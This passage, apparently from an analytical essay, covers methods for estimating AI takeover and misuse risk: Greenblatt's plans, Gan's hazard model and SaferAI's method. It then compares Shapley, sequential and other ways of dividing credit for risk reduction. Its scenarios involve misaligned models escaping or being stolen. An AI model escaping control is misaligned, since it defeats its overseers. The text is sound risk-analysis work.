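Some estimates compare risk across whole scenarios. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, A to E, that require progressively less political will. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

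As in the example of alarmed and complacent worlds, a world with enough political will for Plan A probably also has more safety researchers, more cautious companies and governments that enforce their rules, so the 68-point gap is not a good estimate of a treaty's effect.

The figures could still help estimate the effect of a campaign that changes political will itself. If the campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the total risk would fall by 0.68 percentage points. But a campaign is much more likely to move a world one step along the scale than from one end to the other. A world that barely reached Plan A might also be more dangerous than a typical Plan A world, for example because its governments were close to abandoning the agreement.

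### A model of slower development

Gan's model does specify a particular rule and calculates its effect. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The monthly hazard of losing control of AI is

$$\text{hazard} = (\text{state hazard} + \text{step hazard})\times e^{-S}$$

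*State hazard* is the danger of operating the current model, which builds up as long as the company runs it. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of tentative proposals for regulation. It considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the takeover risk might fall to about 40%. The AI Futures Project offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and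 how hard alignment would be.

Gan also needed to know how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured. The solution was to work backwards from the 75% and the 40%, treating the cap on risk as if it were a 12-month pause at the start:

1. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25), or 1.386.
2. A 40% risk corresponds to −ln(0.60), or 0.511.
3. The company still runs its existing model during the pause, which adds 0.018, so the later hazard has to fall to 0.493.
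4. Safety research must therefore multiply the later hazard by 0.493/1.386, or 0.356, within 12 months, which means removing 8.3% of it each month.

With this productivity, the model can compare different rules. Under one rule, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the same development takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety research.

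| Rule | Productivity of safety research | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As fitted | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 69% of fitted | 8% |
| The same rule | As fitted | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then development with the usual 5% on safety | As fitted | 9% |

Gan highlights the fall from 75% to 8%, but the two figures are based on different productivities. With the fitted productivity in both cases, the rule lowers the risk from 75% to 2%. The rule requires a large sacrifice from customers, who receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

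The model's most informative results assume that safety research achieves nothing. In that case, reserving large shares of computing power for customers and safety research raises the risk by 5.4 points, because slower progress means more months of running dangerous models. Making companies do AI research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. An early pause with all computing power serving customers lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. Without knowing how productive safety research is, an analyst therefore cannot be sure whether some of these rules help or harm.

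The model's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from a guess about how well a cap on risk would work, so the 75%, 8% and 2% are not independent evidence that safety research works. Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". Even if the figures were right, the total risk would be higher, because the model covers only loss of control to misaligned AI, assumes that the company obeys the rule, and leaves out any danger after the most advanced system is complete.

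A cap on monthly risk also doesn't determine the risk over the whole period. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk have a combined risk of 42% over 18 months, close to the AI Futures Project's 40%. Over the 30 months that Gan's rule takes, the same monthly risk would produce a combined risk of 60%.

### Build a model of one route

Where some data exist, an analyst can build a more detailed model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the nonprofit SaferAI developed by modeling cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, the analyst estimates how many groups might attempt it, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The analyst first estimates these quantities for attackers without AI, using historical records where possible. Experts then judge how each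 quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty.

An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose that, without AI, 20 groups are interested in causing a certain catastrophe, each tries once every ten years, and 0.2% of attempts succeed. The annual risk is

$$20 \times 0.1 \times 0.002 = 0.4\%$$

Suppose AI doubles the number of groups and raises both the attempts per group and the success rate by half. The risk becomes 40 × 0.15 × 0.003, or 1.8%, which is 4.5 times as high. A safeguard that stops AI from raising the success rate, but not the number of attempts, lowers the risk only to 1.2%. A company that tested only whether its model helps people succeed would miss the attacks by people whom AI had encouraged to try.

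Murray and colleagues find that when the chance of success is divided into smaller steps, each step is easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI, and the steps show where a safeguard would act. But each extra step can leave out some way of succeeding, and experts may picture different attacks when they estimate different steps. Murray and colleagues recommend splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and leaving out any step that an attacker could skip or whose failure an earlier step already covers.

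Murray and colleagues tested whether expert reviewers were paying attention by giving one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to learn from. Someone reviewing estimates about AI takeover would have much less evidence. The comparison with a world before AI also does not carry over, because AI takeover cannot happen without AI.

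Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes quantitative estimates about biological attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, a typical question in this work is how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. This approach is useful because a trial like Active Site's can measure the increase in that share, and analysts can update the risk estimate as new results arrive.

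### Ask for every combination

For most interventions, nobody has published a usable figure, so an analyst will have to ask experts for one. The analyst should specify the outcome, the period and the baseline, then ask for the risk under every combination of interventions, not just the reduction that each would achieve alone.

Three interventions have eight combinations. The table shows invented answers from one expert about a training method, a security standard and a law on outside testing.

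| In place | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Training method | 14% |
| Security standard | 17% |
| Testing law | 15% |
| Method and standard | 12% |
| Method and law | 8% |
| Standard and law | 16% |
| All three | 7% |

The expert estimated the risk at 15% with the law alone but 16% with the law and the security standard, so adding the standard seems to raise the risk. The analyst should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a standard so strict that outside testers can no longer examine the models properly. If the expert can't think of one, the 16% is probably a mistake. Suppose the expert changes it to 13%.

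According to the answers, the method and the law together lower the risk by 12 points, one more than the sum of their single effects, perhaps because the law gets more companies to use the method. The standard's effect overlaps by one point with each of the others. Someone who saw only the sum of the single effects (14 points) and the joint effect of all three (13 points) might miss that the method and the law reinforce each other.

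A further check compares the table with the expert's view of the present. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that none of the interventions happens, a 20% chance of the method alone, a 20% chance of the law alone and a 10% chance of both. The average risk is then

$$0.5\times20\% + 0.2\times14\% + 0.2\times15\% + 0.1\times8\% = 16.6\%$$

If the same expert puts today's total risk at 10%, the worlds with no intervention already account for all of it, because they contribute 10 points. The expert would have to believe that every other world is perfectly safe or revise one of the figures. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because the worlds that adopt an intervention may be safer for other reasons.

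The number of questions doubles with each added intervention, so five interventions require 32. Few experts will answer that many carefully. The analyst can instead ask about the sets of causes that lead to catastrophe and use the responses to calculate the answers for the combinations, or ask only about the pairs of interventions most likely to overlap or reinforce each other.

When several experts take part, Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the analyst combines the revised figures. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as additional estimators, because so few people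 know both AI and the relevant field. Several copies of one model would probably share the same errors, so their agreement should not count for much.

### Report a range

The starting risk is often the largest source of disagreement. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. Expert opinion in general probably varies even more, because these respondents had all been invited to a meeting about existential risk and had agreed to publish their answers.

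If all 59 experts agreed that an intervention would remove a fifth of the risk, the reduction would be 1 percentage point for the expert who put the risk at 5%, 5 points for the median expert and 19 points for the expert who put it at 95%. The analyst should therefore ask each expert for a baseline risk as well as the risk under each intervention, and calculate each person's reduction before combining the answers. People who share a baseline can still disagree about an intervention, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

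A single expert's range needs the same care. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is between 10% and 30% without an intervention, and that the intervention would halve the risk whatever it is, to between 5% and 15%. The two risks are uncertain for the same reason, so they vary together, and the reduction is between 5 and 15 percentage points. Comparing opposite ends of the two ranges would wrongly suggest that the intervention might do anything from raising the risk by 5 points to lowering it by 25.

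Analysts usually handle this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a baseline and a relative reduction at random from the expert's ranges, calculates the fall in risk, and repeats this thousands of times. For a small example that can be worked out by hand, suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 5%, 20% or 50%, and the intervention is equally likely to remove 10%, 30% or 50% of it, whatever the baseline. The nine reductions run from 0.5 to 25 percentage points, with a median of 5 and an average of 7.5. Reporting only the median would leave out both the 25-point case and the one-in-three chance that the intervention removes 2 points or less.

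## Divide the credit among alignment, security and governance

In the 100 futures used earlier, alignment, security and governance together prevent 16 of the 20 catastrophes, or 80% of the total risk, but their individual effects sum to 160%. Dividing a prize among the three, or reporting each one's contribution without counting catastrophes twice, requires three figures that sum to 80%. Several methods do this, but they give different answers.

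### One order at a time

In 1995, the epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a method that adds interventions one at a time and credits each with the further fall in risk, called its *sequential share*. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, repeat an example about chronic cough. Removing smoking would prevent 41.2% of cases, and removing both smoking and dust at work would prevent 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, removing dust gets credit for the additional 10%.

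In the 100 futures, alignment prevents 12 catastrophes if it comes first, which is 60% of the risk. If security is already in place, alignment prevents 8, or 40%. If governance is already in place, alignment prevents only the 4 in which a misaligned model escapes, or 20%. If both are already in place, alignment prevents none.

| Order | Alignment | Security | Governance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
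| Alignment, security, governance | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Alignment, governance, security | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Security, alignment, governance | 40% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Security, governance, alignment | 0% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Governance, alignment, security | 20% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Governance, security, alignment | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 30% | 80% |

The rows all have the same sum because of how the shares are defined. If *R* is the total risk at the baseline and *R*ₛ is the risk once a set *S* of interventions is in place, the sequential share of intervention *j* after *S* is

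$$\frac{R_S - R_{S \cup \{j\}}}{R}$$

Each step starts from the risk left by the previous one, so the intermediate terms cancel when the reductions are added. Each reduction must be divided by the original risk. After security, alignment lowers the risk from 12% to 4%. That drop of 8 percentage points is 40% of the original 20%, but two thirds of the remaining 12%. The two-thirds figure is a relative reduction, so an organization that reports it can't add it to anyone else's share.

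If the interventions were adopted one after another, the row for that order shows what each one added at the time. Often they are adopted together or haven't been adopted yet, so the analyst has to choose an order. Mason and Tu report that Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor that has the largest effect by itself. That rule doesn't help here, because alignment and governance tie at 60%. Whichever goes first gets the full 60%, and the other gets 20% or nothing.

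### Average over every order

Eide and Gefeller also proposed averaging each factor's sequential shares over all possible orders. Epidemiologists call the result the average attributable fraction. It is the same quantity the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game. This average, the *Shapley share*, is 30% for alignment, 20% for security and 30% for governance.

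The average doesn't require a list of every order. With three interventions, each one comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third, and comes second after each of the others in a sixth. For alignment this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(60\%) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40\%) + \tfrac{1}{6}(20\%) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0\%) = 30\%$$

Ten interventions can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. But Ferguson and O’Connell point out that every sequential share is a difference between two joint effects, and ten interventions have only 1,023 joint effects. For longer lists, they suggest averaging over about 1,000 orders picked at random.

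The 100 futures also allow a shortcut. In each preventable catastrophe, either of exactly two interventions would have been enough alone, so those two split the credit equally. Alignment gets half of 8 and half of 4, which is 6 of the 20 catastrophes, or 30%.

Other structures divide the credit less evenly. In an earlier variant, either alignment or governance alone could prevent six of the 16 catastrophes. Governance alone, or alignment and security together, could prevent another four. The last six required at least two interventions, and any two were enough. The single effects are 30% for alignment, 0% for security and 50% for governance, while the Shapley shares are 28.3%, 13.3% and 38.3%. Security gets credit even though it prevents nothing alone, because in some of the orders in which interventions can be added, it completes a pair that prevents a catastrophe.

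The same calculation works equally well on an expert's estimates. The expert in the previous section gave a risk for all eight combinations of a training method, a security standard and a testing law, with a joint effect of 13 points. After the expert's correction, the Shapley shares are 6 points for the method, 2 for the standard and 5 for the law. With the original mistake (a risk of 16% instead of 13% with the standard and the law together), they would have been 7, 1.5 and 4.5. The mistaken answer concerned a world without the training method, yet it gave the method an extra point. A Shapley share depends on every combination, including ones nobody expects, so an error in any of them can affect every intervention's share.

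*Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) proposes reporting how much a contributor's sequential share varies from order to order. In the 100 futures, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points for alignment and for governance, and 16 for security, nearly as large as the shares themselves. This spread measures the effect of order rather than error in the estimates, so better data might not reduce it. It would be zero if each intervention prevented different catastrophes, because the order would then make no difference.

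### Why these shares and no others

The Shapley share is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The shares sum to the joint effect.
2. An intervention that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
3. Two interventions that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
4. If the risk has several parts, such as separate routes, an intervention's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

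Kargin notes that dropping any one of these allows infinitely many other rules. The post *Shapley values an introductory example* says that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct, but that Shapley values have sensible properties.

The third condition is the contestable one here. It requires alignment and governance to get equal shares because they prevent the same number of catastrophes in every combination, and it excludes all other facts about them. Many people would want the division to reflect the effort involved if the alignment method took a thousand researchers ten years and the law took one committee a month. They might also want it to reflect timing if the law had been in force for years before anyone started work on the method.

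Without this condition, every row of the table would be an acceptable division, because crediting interventions in a fixed order satisfies the other three conditions. Any weighted average of the rows would also be acceptable. Alignment's share could then be anything from zero to 60%, depending on which row or average the analyst chooses.

Equal treatment is less controversial in epidemiology. Kargin reports a study of heart attacks by Land and Gefeller, in which eliminating smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol would lower the incidence by 77%. The Shapley method divided that 77% into 41% for LDL cholesterol, 21% for smoking, and 8% and 7% for the other two. Unlike risk factors, laboratories and legislators might object to equal treatment on the grounds that they were there first.

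### Follow the order of causes

Mason and Tu prefer to choose one order and justify it by how the causes influence one another. In their example, smoking during pregnancy makes low birth weight more likely, and both raise the child's risk of intellectual disability. Some of the harm from low birth weight is therefore due to smoking. They credit the earlier cause with its total effect, including any part that passes through later causes, and the later cause with only the part of its effect that the earlier one didn't bring about. If the two shares don't sum to the joint effect, Mason and Tu report the difference separately as an interaction. In one of their invented datasets, the joint effect of 50% consists of 14.3% for the earlier cause, 29.1% for the later one and 6.6% for the interaction.

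To apply the idea to the 100 futures, suppose that in two of the four futures where a misaligned model escapes, the company neglected security only because the law allowed it to. Stricter rules would have prevented those two catastrophes by improving security. Governance by itself now prevents 14 catastrophes, or 70% of the risk. Security still gets credit for the other six catastrophes that involve weak security, or 30%. Together the two interventions prevent 80%, so the interaction is −20%, because the four catastrophes with a stolen model, which either intervention would have prevented, are counted twice.

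The method avoids the serious error of adjusting for something that the factor being studied has itself changed. Mason and Tu describe artificial data in which babies born at high altitude are lighter but no more likely to die. If an analyst adjusts for birth weight and altitude together, altitude appears to protect babies. If the analyst enters altitude first, its share is correctly zero. An analyst of AI policy could make a similar mistake by comparing companies with equally good security and concluding that a security law achieves nothing, when the law is the reason some of them have good security.

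Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) keep the average over all orders in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, but also count effects that pass through other causes. They define each share by comparing the actual world with hypothetical worlds in which certain risk factors were always absent. For example, a better diet also lowers some people's blood pressure. A later campaign against high blood pressure then achieves less, both because the better diet has already prevented some strokes and because fewer people still have high blood pressure.

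They applied this to ten risk factors in a study of strokes in 32 countries. Removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of strokes. When they included the effects of physical inactivity through factors such as blood pressure and waist size, its average share rose from 16.5% to 19.5%, while that of high blood pressure fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%. They warn that such figures are only as accurate as the assumed diagram of causes, which is at best a rough approximation.

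In the modified 100 futures, any one of the three interventions would prevent the two catastrophes in which lax rules led to weak security, so each gets a third of the credit for them. The Shapley shares become 28.3% for alignment, 18.3% for security and 33.3% for governance. Overlooking the law's effect on security would have left governance's share at 30%.

For AI, counting indirect effects within the average seems better than assuming a single causal order. Rules affect how companies protect and train their models, but a theft or an alarming experiment can also lead to new rules. Mason and Tu acknowledge that their results depend on the order the analyst assumes, and that their method can't show whether that order is right.

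### Who counts as a contributor

All of these calculations treat alignment as one contributor. If two teams each develop half of the alignment method, and neither half works alone, the shares of the credit change even though the same catastrophes happen in the same futures.

In the eight futures where either alignment or governance would be enough, governance and the two teams now share the credit. Governance gets the credit unless both teams come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. Its share of these futures therefore rises from a half to two thirds, and each team gets a sixth. Security's share rises in the same way in the four futures with an escape.

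| How alignment is counted | Alignment, total | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Two teams, both needed | 20% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Two teams, either one enough | 40% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which each team develops a complete method. Alignment's total rises to 40%, although the second method prevents nothing extra. If funding were allocated by these shares, a laboratory could get more money by splitting into two groups that do the same work.

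*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues for using these shares to measure charitable impact and gives an example with costs. A government spends 60 million dollars to vaccinate 30% of a state's 10 million people. A charity then spends 100,000 dollars on reminders, which raise the figure to 35%. The charity's Shapley share is half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at a cost of 40 cents each. But if the government is counted as ten agencies, all indispensable, the charity's share falls to an eleventh of the extra vaccinations. Its cost per vaccination rises more than fivefold, to 2.20 dollars, though only the description of the government has changed.

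Another rule, the *Banzhaf value*, partly solves the problem. It gives every combination of the other contributors equal weight, regardless of size. With one alignment team, it gives the same 30% for alignment, 20% for security and 30% for governance. With two alignment teams that need each other, alignment's total stays at 30%, but security rises to 25% and governance to 40%. The credits then add up to 95%, although the interventions together still remove only 80% of the risk.

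The best practical answer is probably to agree on the list of contributors before anyone calculates a share, and to list parties separately only if each could have decided on its own whether to take part. Two teams under one director would then count as one contributor. This prevents the more obvious manipulation, but a law passed by two chambers of a legislature and signed by a president could still count as the work of one contributor or three.

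### The bricklayers

Some scientists think that trying to divide the credit is a mistake. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known argument for this view in 1974, when he attacked attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of the 1974 article), he explains that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

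The Shapley method gives each man half the credit for the wall because the wall needs both of them. It doesn't measure anything about their work. If the wall also needed a third man to fetch water for the mortar, the bricklayer's share would fall to a third, although he laid the same bricks.

In Kenneth Rothman's model of component causes, a catastrophe that needs both a misaligned model and lax rules is wholly due to each, which leads to a similar objection. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* concludes that crediting a case of disease to one such cause rather than another is often arbitrary. It endorses the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's 1978 argument that dividing causation among interacting factors is meaningless, both for understanding the causes and for predicting what an intervention would do.

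Lewontin made an exception for causes that are entirely independent. Suppose one intervention prevents only takeovers by misaligned AI, another prevents only the misuse of stolen models, and no future would contain both catastrophes. Each intervention's share of the credit then equals its single effect, whatever order the interventions are added in. The dispute concerns only catastrophes that more than one intervention could have prevented, or that needed several interventions to prevent. All 16 catastrophes in the 100 futures fall into one of these two groups.

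Some philosophers reply that we can define a degree of contribution. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, count something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, which is close to Rothman's idea. They use game theory to measure degrees of contribution, which they argue can have a clear and even empirical meaning.

A measure of this kind can count the sufficient sets in which each condition is necessary. Suppose a catastrophe needs lax rules and either a misaligned model or a stolen one, and that all three conditions are present. Three sets are sufficient: lax rules with the misaligned model, lax rules with the stolen model, and all three together. Lax rules are necessary in all three sets. The misaligned model and the stolen model are each necessary in only one, because the set of all three would still be sufficient without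 either one of them. The counts of 3, 1 and 1 add up to 5, so lax rules contributed 60% and the other conditions 20% each.

This reflects a real difference, since the catastrophe required the lax rules but would have happened with only one of the two models. The Shapley method instead assigns 67% to the lax rules and 17% to each model. Both calculations are correct, and no further fact about the catastrophe could show which one measures the "true" contribution.

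The question matters in the ethics of war, where some writers hold that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio objects in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that this argument assumes causation has degrees. In *Causal Contribution*, Kaiserman (2016) takes the middle position that causation itself has no degrees but causes can contribute to an effect to different extents.

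One puzzle in this debate involves two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. In the first version, either bullet would have killed him, and in the second, it took both. Each assassin contributed more in the second version if contribution means being close to necessary, but more in the first if it means being close to sufficient. Each assassin's Shapley share of the death is a half in both versions, which doesn't settle how much of a cause either of them was.

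### Full credit for everyone

An alternative is to credit each party with all of the risk reduction that would be lost without its contribution. In the earlier example, a new alignment method and a law requiring companies to use it together lower the risk by 8 points. The researchers can claim all 8 points, because they would all be lost without the method, and the legislators can claim 6, because that many would be lost without the law. These claims add up to 14 points, although the total reduction is only 8. The Shapley shares, 5 points for the method and 3 for the law, add up to 8.

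Defenders of simply comparing outcomes with and without each party see no paradox in separate claims that sum to 14 when the joint figure is 8. The researchers' figure compares the actual world with one that has the law but no method, the legislators' figure compares it with one that has the method but no law, and the joint figure compares it with one that has neither. Because the comparisons differ, the first two figures need not add up to the third. Suppose someone pulls a drowning child from a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid until it arrives, and the child would have died if any one of these had been missing. Each action saved the child's life, but the rescuer saved only one life.

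This argument is right about the arithmetic. The mistake is to add the figures, not to calculate them. Sempere's case for Shapley shares is that people go wrong when they use the separate figures to reward themselves or to choose what to do:

- Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. Without either of them, the world would still have had it from the other, so each man's separate impact is zero. Shapley shares give them half each.
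- If people get credit only for what they add to others' commitments, everyone has a reason to wait. A donor who gives last, and so completes a project, can claim all of its value and treat the earlier donors as dupes. The Shapley share is the same whoever gives first.
- Alice and Bob have 1,000 dollars each. Project P needs all 2,000 dollars and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R need 1,000 dollars each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to support P, each has an impact of 15 by joining in and only 10 by switching. They end up with 15 units in total, when Q and R would have produced 20. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for Q and R, which points them to the better plan.

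The example of Alice and Bob works only while both can still change their minds. If Bob has already paid for half of P and can't get the money back, Alice can produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she compared her 7.5-unit share of P with the 10 units from Q, she would choose Q, which produces less. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same objection to the idea that people should maximize their share of a joint benefit.

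Supporters of Shapley shares answer that Bob's payment is now part of the baseline, so Alice is the only remaining contributor and her share is the full 15. This fixes the method, but only by making the Shapley share equal to the ordinary difference between outcomes with and without Alice's gift. Comparing those outcomes could also have solved the original problem, if Alice had considered the effect of proposing Q and R to Bob before either of them paid.

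### What a division is good for

Dividing credit is most useful when people have to share a fixed amount. Suppose a government offers $8 million for the reduction in risk across the 100 futures. Paying each field for its single effect at the same rate would cost $16 million. Shapley shares give $3 million to alignment, $2 million to security and $3 million to governance, and nobody gains by claiming to have come first.

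The same method can divide costs. Suppose one AI company would have to pay 10 million dollars for a secure testing centre and another 6 million, but they could share one for 12 million. If we average over the two orders in which they could join, the first company pays 8 million and the second pays 4 million, so each saves 2 million. Courts face a related problem when several companies' products contributed to one illness. *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (Eide, 2008) lists apportioning such responsibility as a use of attributable fractions. A court might still reject equal treatment if one company had hidden the danger and another had not known about it.

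Shares can also prevent double counting in a public report. A foundation that supports all three interventions can publish 30%, 20% and 30%, and readers can add them without exceeding the joint effect. The foundation should also state the method, list the contributors and publish the single effects beside the shares. Otherwise a reader may think that alignment would lower the risk by 30%.

Alignment's Shapley share is 30% whatever is already in place, but its sequential share is 60%, 40%, 20% or zero, depending on what came before it. Anyone deciding whether to fund alignment work needs the sequential share that matches the current situation. In this example, alignment work prevents no further catastrophes if security and governance have both succeeded.

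## Use the estimate to decide what to do next

A funder choosing between interventions needs to know how much further each one would lower the total risk, given what other people are likely to do. A share of credit doesn't measure this. In the 100 futures, alignment has a larger Shapley share than security (30% against 20%), but once governance is in place, they are equally useful because each can prevent only the four catastrophes in which a misaligned model escapes.

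Usually nobody knows in advance what others will achieve. If governance has a 50% chance of success, alignment prevents either 12 catastrophes or 4, for an average of 8. Security prevents either 8 or 4, for an average of 6.

| What else is in place | Alignment prevents | Security prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 |
| Governance, with an even chance | 8 | 6 |
| Governance, for certain | 4 | 4 |
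| Governance and the other of the two | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share, in futures | 6 | 4 |

In general, the expected effect of intervention *j* is

$$\sum_S P(S)\,(R_S - R_{S \cup \{j\}})$$

where *P*(*S*) is the probability that others will put exactly the set *S* in place, and *R*ₛ is the total risk with that set. A Shapley share averages the same differences but replaces the probabilities with fixed weights. In this example, those weights happen to suit a funder who thinks that each of the other two interventions has an independent 50% chance. Alignment's expected effect is then the average of 12, 8, 4 and 0, which is 6 futures, or 30% of the original 20. A funder with any other forecast should use different weights.

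### Should a funder maximize its Shapley value?

Sempere also argued for using Shapley values to choose projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post by David Manheim, supports this with an example of three vaccine makers, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two are certain to try, a maker changes the outcome only if it succeeds and they both fail, a 12.5% chance. The three makers' figures sum to 37.5%, but the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. Manheim worries that funders who rely on the 12.5% may all decide not to pay.

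In the discussion below the post, a commenter supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 units and that each attempt costs 2:

| Attempts | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value minus cost | Change from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 | −1 |

One or two attempts are best. If each maker assumes that the others will try, it expects to add 1 unit at a cost of 2, so all three stay out and nobody gets a vaccine, the outcome Manheim worries about. Shapley values lead to a different mistake. Three attempts have a net value of 1 unit, so each maker's Shapley value is a third of a unit. Because this is positive, all three try, and the third spends 2 units on largely redundant work that adds only 1.

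Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive Shapley value shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that each maker should also consider its other options. Doing so can still lead to the wrong decision, because identical makers have identical shares and so all make the same choice. If each could produce 1.5 units per unit of cost elsewhere, all three would abandon the vaccine, because each maker's share of its expected value is only about 1.2 per unit of cost. Yet a single attempt at the vaccine would produce 2 per unit of cost.

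Estimating the difference each maker would make works well if the makers know what the others are doing. If they decide in turn, the first adds 4 units for a cost of 2, the second breaks even and the third stays out. They could also agree on who will try. Manheim objects that a large funder never really moves last, because other funders will respond to its choices in later years. That is a good reason to include those responses in the estimate, even though they are hard to predict, but I don't think it justifies replacing the estimate with a share of credit.

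### Teams that choose at the same time

Shares can still help people coordinate when they choose separately. Suppose one team can work on project P, which would lower the risk by 10 points, or project Q, which would lower it by 9. A second team can work on P or on project R, which would lower the risk by 1 point. If both teams work on P, they lower the risk by no more than one team would.

If the first team is on P and the second on R, the total is 11 points. The total would be 19 with the first team on Q and the second on P, but neither team can raise it by moving alone, so teams that look only at the difference they make will stay where they are. If the teams instead share credit equally, the second team moves to P, where it gets 5 points instead of 1, and the first then moves to Q, where it gets 9 instead of 5.

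But the same rule can cause duplication. If both teams can choose between P and a project worth 4 points, both will choose P and get 5 points each. The total is then 10, but it would have been 14 if one team had chosen the other project. A team that counted only what it added to the total would have switched.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove that rules for assigning credit face a general trade-off when separate teams have overlapping work and know only about their own options. Under any rule that always keeps the best joint plan stable, the teams may get stuck at half the achievable value. The rules with the best guarantee secure about 63% of that value, but may give teams a reason to abandon the best plan. One extra piece of information, roughly the value of the most valuable untaken project, removes the trade-off. For AI safety, this suggests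 that a coordinator could do more good by publishing a list of neglected projects than by improving the formula for credit.

The best rule for rewarding teams also depends on how their work interacts. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) shows that equal sharing gives the best worst-case guarantee when contributions reinforce one another. When contributions overlap, neither equal sharing nor crediting each team with the difference it makes is generally best.

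Payments from a fixed budget raise a similar problem. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies contributors who know their own costs and decide whether to take part. One rule pays each contributor the budget multiplied by the fraction of the total value that would be lost without them. If returns diminish and each contributor's cost is small compared with the budget, this rule always has a stable outcome, in which no one wants to join or leave, and every stable outcome achieves at least about half of the best possible value. Under Shapley payments, there may be no stable outcome.

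Consider the $8 million that a government offered for risk reduction in the 100 futures, and suppose that each field's work costs $1 million. Shapley payments attract all three fields, and security earns $2 million although alignment and governance already prevent all 16 preventable catastrophes. Under the other rule, alignment and governance each add 4 of the 16 and earn $2 million. Security would add nothing and earn nothing, so it stays out. (If alignment or governance might fail, security would have some value as a backup, and the payment should include it.)

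This rule fails when interventions reinforce each other. In the earlier example, anyone following it would pay for 14 points of risk reduction from the alignment method and the law, which together achieve only 8, and would exceed the budget.

Rewarding people according to their Shapley values can be useful when they choose separately, especially if their work is complementary, as supporters of the method argue. But critics are right that a funder deciding how to use its own money should choose the option with the largest expected reduction in risk, if it can predict what others will do or agree on a plan with them.

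### From a reduction to a decision

As with the campaign for a testing law, the funder has to multiply the reduction by the increase in the chance of success that the money would bring. The next step is to compare the result with the cost. Suppose that governance still has an even chance, that neither of the programmes below would happen without the funder, and that their successes are independent:

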